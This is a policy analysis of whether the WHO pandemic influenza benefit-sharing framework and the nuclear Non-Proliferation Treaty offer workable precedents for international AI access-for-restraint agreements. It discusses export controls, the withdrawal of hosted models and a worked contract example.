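Few writers on AI, if any, seem to use the influenza framework as a model. O'Keefe does not mention it, and Dennis and colleagues discuss neither it nor PABS, the wider pathogen system still under negotiation. Belfield relies mainly on nuclear institutions, and his other comparisons include chemical weapons inspections, the physics laboratory CERN and the F-35 fighter programme. The case for learning from influenza must therefore rest on the similarities between the two exchanges, with little support from the AI proposals.

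### Why recipients might not benefit

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) cite pathogen sharing as a warning. They argue that benefit sharing in global health tends to fall short, and that countries of the Global Majority usually don't get pandemic products and other benefits in return for their genetic resources. They see a similar pattern in space exploration, which the UN said should benefit everyone but in which most countries remain far behind. They do not name the influenza framework, which has a more mixed record than the one they describe.

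They propose that countries find more bargaining power. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, and they suggest that it could demand access to advanced systems and the means to build its own. Love's proposal to make vaccine makers share benefits as a condition of sale similarly relies on companies wanting to enter a market. This approach would help India more directly than it would help a small, poor country, which would need larger countries to bargain on its behalf. O'Keefe also concedes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit programmes have fallen short. He concludes that AI benefits would have to be ambitious and that recipients should help design them from the start.

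Dennis and colleagues also raise the concern that benefit sharing may be redundant, because AI already spreads through the market and much of the world can download models that are close to the best. Their price figures show that cost can still keep people out. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model through a hosted service cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But they add that the price of using advanced models was falling rapidly, so this barrier may not last.

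Some benefit sharing is still useful when models are cheap, because people also need electricity, an internet connection and a suitable device. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Falling prices are a bigger problem for conditional access, because a government will not accept restrictions to get something it can buy cheaply or download for free. The supplying states would have to offer large sums of money, or things that remain scarce, such as the newest chips and models.

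Those are also the things they may be least willing to give up, so there is a serious risk that they will break their promises. Rich countries have a long-standing target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns and was to give anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon that structure. A country that had planned around promised AI access could end up worse off than if nobody had offered it. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep promises that are legally binding from the start. They also call for ways to hold suppliers to account, but do not say who could force a powerful state to keep its promises.

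They also warn that benefit sharing may become a means of coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Belfield's agreement is open to this complaint because relief from export controls is part of what it offers. A foreign supplier could also offer fair terms at first, then threaten to cut off hospitals and ministries once they depend on its model. Even ordinary contract terms can limit a recipient. Many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for the receiving countries to adapt green technology to local conditions.

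Dennis and colleagues would involve low- and middle-income countries in designing any scheme. That should produce fairer terms, but the supplier could still cut off access later. O'Keefe wants to keep that power because, if a country could leave the agreement with its chips and model weights, the benefits would help spread the technology the agreement was supposed to contain. Hosted access solves this problem but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Letting the recipient download the model would give it secure access but end the supplier's control. O'Keefe says that benefits must both empower recipients and withstand their defection, but he leaves open how to design them.

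## Whether the influenza bargain carries over to AI

The influenza framework is a useful precedent for the AI proposals only if the two exchanges are alike in the ways that make the bargain work. The argument from precedent rests on four premises:

1. Each side holds something the other needs.
2. Suppliers can withhold the benefit from those who refuse the terms.
3. The duty to share binds the firms that profit.
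4. Suppliers can share the benefit safely.

Even for influenza, these conditions hold imperfectly, since companies may be able to work from sequence data and governments can block vaccine exports. AI meets some of the conditions better than influenza does and others much worse.

### What states could offer

In most AI proposals, the states that want access offer a promise of restraint, where Indonesia could offer a virus.

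A promise not to train a frontier model is most valuable when it comes from a state that could otherwise do harm, and few states can train one. In 2024, Belfield expected a single training run to cost billions of dollars soon, and then tens of billions. A poor country could not afford one anyway, so a supplier has little reason to offer anything in return for its promise. The bargain would favour countries close to the frontier, and it might even reward a government for starting a risky programme that it could later offer to stop.

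Restraint is worth more with chips, because they can pass through countries that don't make them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. US officials cited the risk that chips would be diverted from these countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So Indonesia again controls something a richer country cares about. But the United States could impose the licences without Indonesia's consent, whereas in 2006 nobody could make Indonesia hand over its viruses.

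Restraint does have one advantage over a virus sample. Once a country sends a sample, it has no control over it, which is part of the weakness Rourke found in the influenza contracts. Regulating AI is ongoing, so neither side has to fulfill its part of the bargain years before the other. The state can stop regulating if the promised access stops, and the supplier can end the access if the state abandons the rules.

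States could also offer data. Dennis and colleagues describe public data trusts, which would license data to AI developers for a percentage of the revenue. Languages with little text online would be an obvious place to start, but the AI company Cohere's Aya project has already collected and published data in dozens of them. Developers also generate a growing share of their training data with their own models. Love's objection about tracing virus sequences through AI models applies here too.

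Electricity looks more promising. Belfield estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. A country with spare power and land could host data centres and ask for part of their capacity in return. It would keep some leverage once they were built, because the owners could not easily move them. Minerals probably give a country less leverage, since buyers can stockpile them or look for another mine. Market access is mainly useful in bargaining for countries as large as India.

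Each side therefore has something the other needs if the state has a big market, surplus electricity or a place on the chip supply routes. Many of the poorest countries have none of these. The influenza system avoids this problem because WHO distributes vaccine by need. An AI agreement could do the same if states bargained as a bloc and shared what they obtained, though the stronger members would have to accept less than they could get alone.

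### Whether suppliers can withhold access

Anyone can copy a virus sequence or an open-weight model almost for free once it is public. Before release, a developer has firmer control over a model's weights than Indonesia had over H5N1, because the weights stay with the developer unless it releases them or somebody steals them, whereas a virus crosses borders by itself.

A supplier has almost no leverage left once it publishes a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway. A supplier that never publishes its own weights can still lose its leverage when a competitor publishes comparable ones. Özcan and colleagues cite researchers who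 estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink. On that estimate, a new model would lose most of its bargaining value within two years, and perhaps within months.

Hosted models are easier to withhold. On 7 April 2026, for example, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. The company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). About 50 partners had access at first. In June the company added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

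Ten days after that expansion, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the company had released for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

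Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were then the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

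These events are good evidence that a supplier can withdraw a hosted model within hours. They also make conditional access look unappealing, because the order depended on nationality. A foreign government that had followed every safety rule would have lost the service along with everyone else. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Each time access is withheld, other countries have more reason to find a supplier who cannot cut them off.

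Chips are harder to replace than models. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But a company can rent chips in another country, and Chinese companies could get American computing power this way. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the November rule was designed to stop the use of remote access to get around existing restrictions.

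Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. It removes an export category for model weights, created in January 2025, which officials had decided not to enforce. The United States therefore has a standing system for controlling chips, but it used a single order to act against the models in June.

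The United States has also attached conditions to chip sales. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, that a third party had tested the chips and that safeguards limited remote use. These conditions concern the sale and the users. An AI safety agreement would require more, since the buyer's government would have to regulate its own developers.

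### Who would hold the contract

WHO can contract with vaccine makers because its laboratory network has the viruses they want. A body with the same role for AI would need to have something that AI companies want, and no international organisation currently does.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency comes closest, but it would deal with states and would have no power over an AI company unless its members gave it some. Members could let a company sell in their markets only if it had a contract with the agency, as Love proposes for vaccine makers. Belfield expects frontier regulation to involve only 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies, so the agency would have few contracts to negotiate.

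A contract with the developer might not be enough, though. A vaccine maker usually controls its factory, but an AI company may run its models on someone else's machines. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offers Mythos Preview to approved customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A promise to reserve computing capacity would therefore have to bind the cloud provider as well.

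The company's home government is a bigger obstacle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. This deal exchanged access for safety commitments, and it worked because the government could close the company's market. But the company made its commitments to the US government, and its foreign customers gained no right to uninterrupted service.

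If an international agency had held a contract with Anthropic that June, the company would have had to break either the contract or American law. SMTA2 offers little help, because WHO's model text leaves termination, liability and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing) "to be agreed by the parties". An AI contract would have to settle these points in advance, and the company's home state would also have to sign and promise not to interrupt the service. That state would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the ground for the June order. The premise that the duty binds the firms that profit could therefore be true under the contract's terms but fail in a crisis.

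### Sharing a model that can do harm

A model that finds software flaws is useful to people who want to exploit them as well as to those who want to repair them, whereas a country cannot use a vaccine dose to attack its neighbours. According to Anthropic, the first Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

A risky AI model is more like the viruses themselves. The influenza network ships dangerous material between countries, and SMTA2 limits onward transfers and requires recipients to follow WHO guidelines and national biosafety standards. Glasswing worked similarly, with selected recipients and security requirements. The PIP Framework is therefore a fair precedent for giving such a model to competent institutions, but a poor one for giving it to whole populations, which advocates of faster growth in poorer countries would eventually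 want.

Hosted access reduces the danger because the supplier can watch for misuse. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside groups spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, and none of them found a universal method of defeating them. Anthropic still doubts that any company can make a model perfectly resistant to such methods. It relies partly on monitoring, and keeps customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. A foreign ministry that uses the model would have to accept that an American company stores its requests for 30 days.

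With an open-weight model, the ministry can keep its data at home, but the developer can no longer monitor users. Users can remove the safeguards cheaply or damage them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by training it further on their own data.

This creates a difficulty that the influenza system does not have. States would be most willing to accept restrictions in exchange for the newest models, but these are also the riskiest to share. Suppliers could offer narrower tools instead. Dennis and colleagues suggest AI for cyber defence and for detecting disease outbreaks, which would protect the supplier too, and they note that the United States shares satellite tracking data even with China to prevent collisions. Such tools would be safer to share, but few governments would accept costly limits on their own AI industry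 to get them.

### The nuclear treaty as a precedent for restraint

The PIP Framework does not require any state to forgo a capability, and the licensing options in SMTA2 would even help countries build their own vaccine industries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the more relevant precedent for an agreement in which states give something up.

Under that treaty, which has been in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections. The treaty also affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to exchanging the equipment and knowledge needed for it. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

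Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. A state that gives up the bomb also gains if its neighbours do the same, and many states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. If those were the main reasons states joined, a treaty on dangerous AI would need to offer security as well, and access to models might be only a small part of its appeal.

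Peaceful nuclear assistance has also helped a country build a bomb. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. This doesn't fully separate civilian from military use, since the same centrifuges can produce both, but AI has no comparable measure. A model that writes software for a hospital may also be able to find a way to break into the hospital's systems. Chips are easier to count than models, so Belfield bases his proposal on them. He concedes that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms,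 or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

Sobhan reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Officials who accept that comparison have a reason to want a nonproliferation treaty, but also a reason to withhold the models, even though access to them would give other states a reason to sign.

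### An invented contract for 10% of capacity

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI company can answer 20 billion requests a day. It signs a contract with an international agency to reserve 10% of its capacity, or 2 billion requests a day, for 40 states that adopt agreed safety rules. These states pay half a cent per request, and everyone else pays one cent.

**Demand surges.** A wave of cyberattacks leaves every government and business wanting more help from AI, and other customers offer 3 cents per request. The company could sell the reserved capacity to them for $60 million a day, but the 40 states pay only $10 million for it. Keeping the promise therefore costs the company $50 million a day, and it would have a reason to default if the penalty were any smaller. Even if it kept the promise, the states would run short if their own demand tripled to 6 billion requests, because the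 reserve would cover only a third of them.

Richer governments might already have reserved capacity for themselves. Britain did this for pandemic influenza vaccine through the UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023) with Seqirus. An AI supplier's home government might also put domestic customers first. The January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China capped the computing power exported at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

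The contract would therefore have to promise 10% of the capacity in operation at any moment, just as SMTA2 promises a share of "real time" vaccine production. The AI version would have the advantage that states would use their share from the first day, so the agency would notice a shortfall within hours, whereas WHO has had no chance since 2011 to see whether vaccine makers will deliver.

Suppose one of the 40 states breaks the rules by letting a local developer skip its safety tests. The company could cut the state off that afternoon, whereas WHO could not take back vaccine that people had already received. But the agency, not the company, should decide whether to cut the state off, because the company would earn an extra $1 million a day by selling the state's 200 million daily requests at full price. The freed capacity should go to the other 39 states.

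An immediate cut-off would also hurt hospitals and schools that had nothing to do with the decision. The agency could give notice, then freeze the state's allowance, and end the service only if the state still refused to comply. That would be fairer, but it might give the developer time to finish training its model.

**A rival offers an open-weight model.** The contract saves this state $365 million a year compared with the ordinary price. If following the safety rules costs it $200 million a year, it gains $165 million a year by staying in the agreement. Then a rival publishes a model of the same quality, which the state can run for 0.6 cents per request. The contract now saves it only a tenth of a cent per request, or $73 million a year, so the state would be $127 million a year better off leaving.

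To keep it, the company would have to cut its price from 0.5 cents to about 0.33, or offer a newer model that the rival could not match. The state would still need chips to run the downloaded model, so a chip supplier would keep leverage that the AI company had lost. Price might not be decisive, because after June 2026 some governments might pay an extra tenth of a cent for a model that nobody abroad can switch off.
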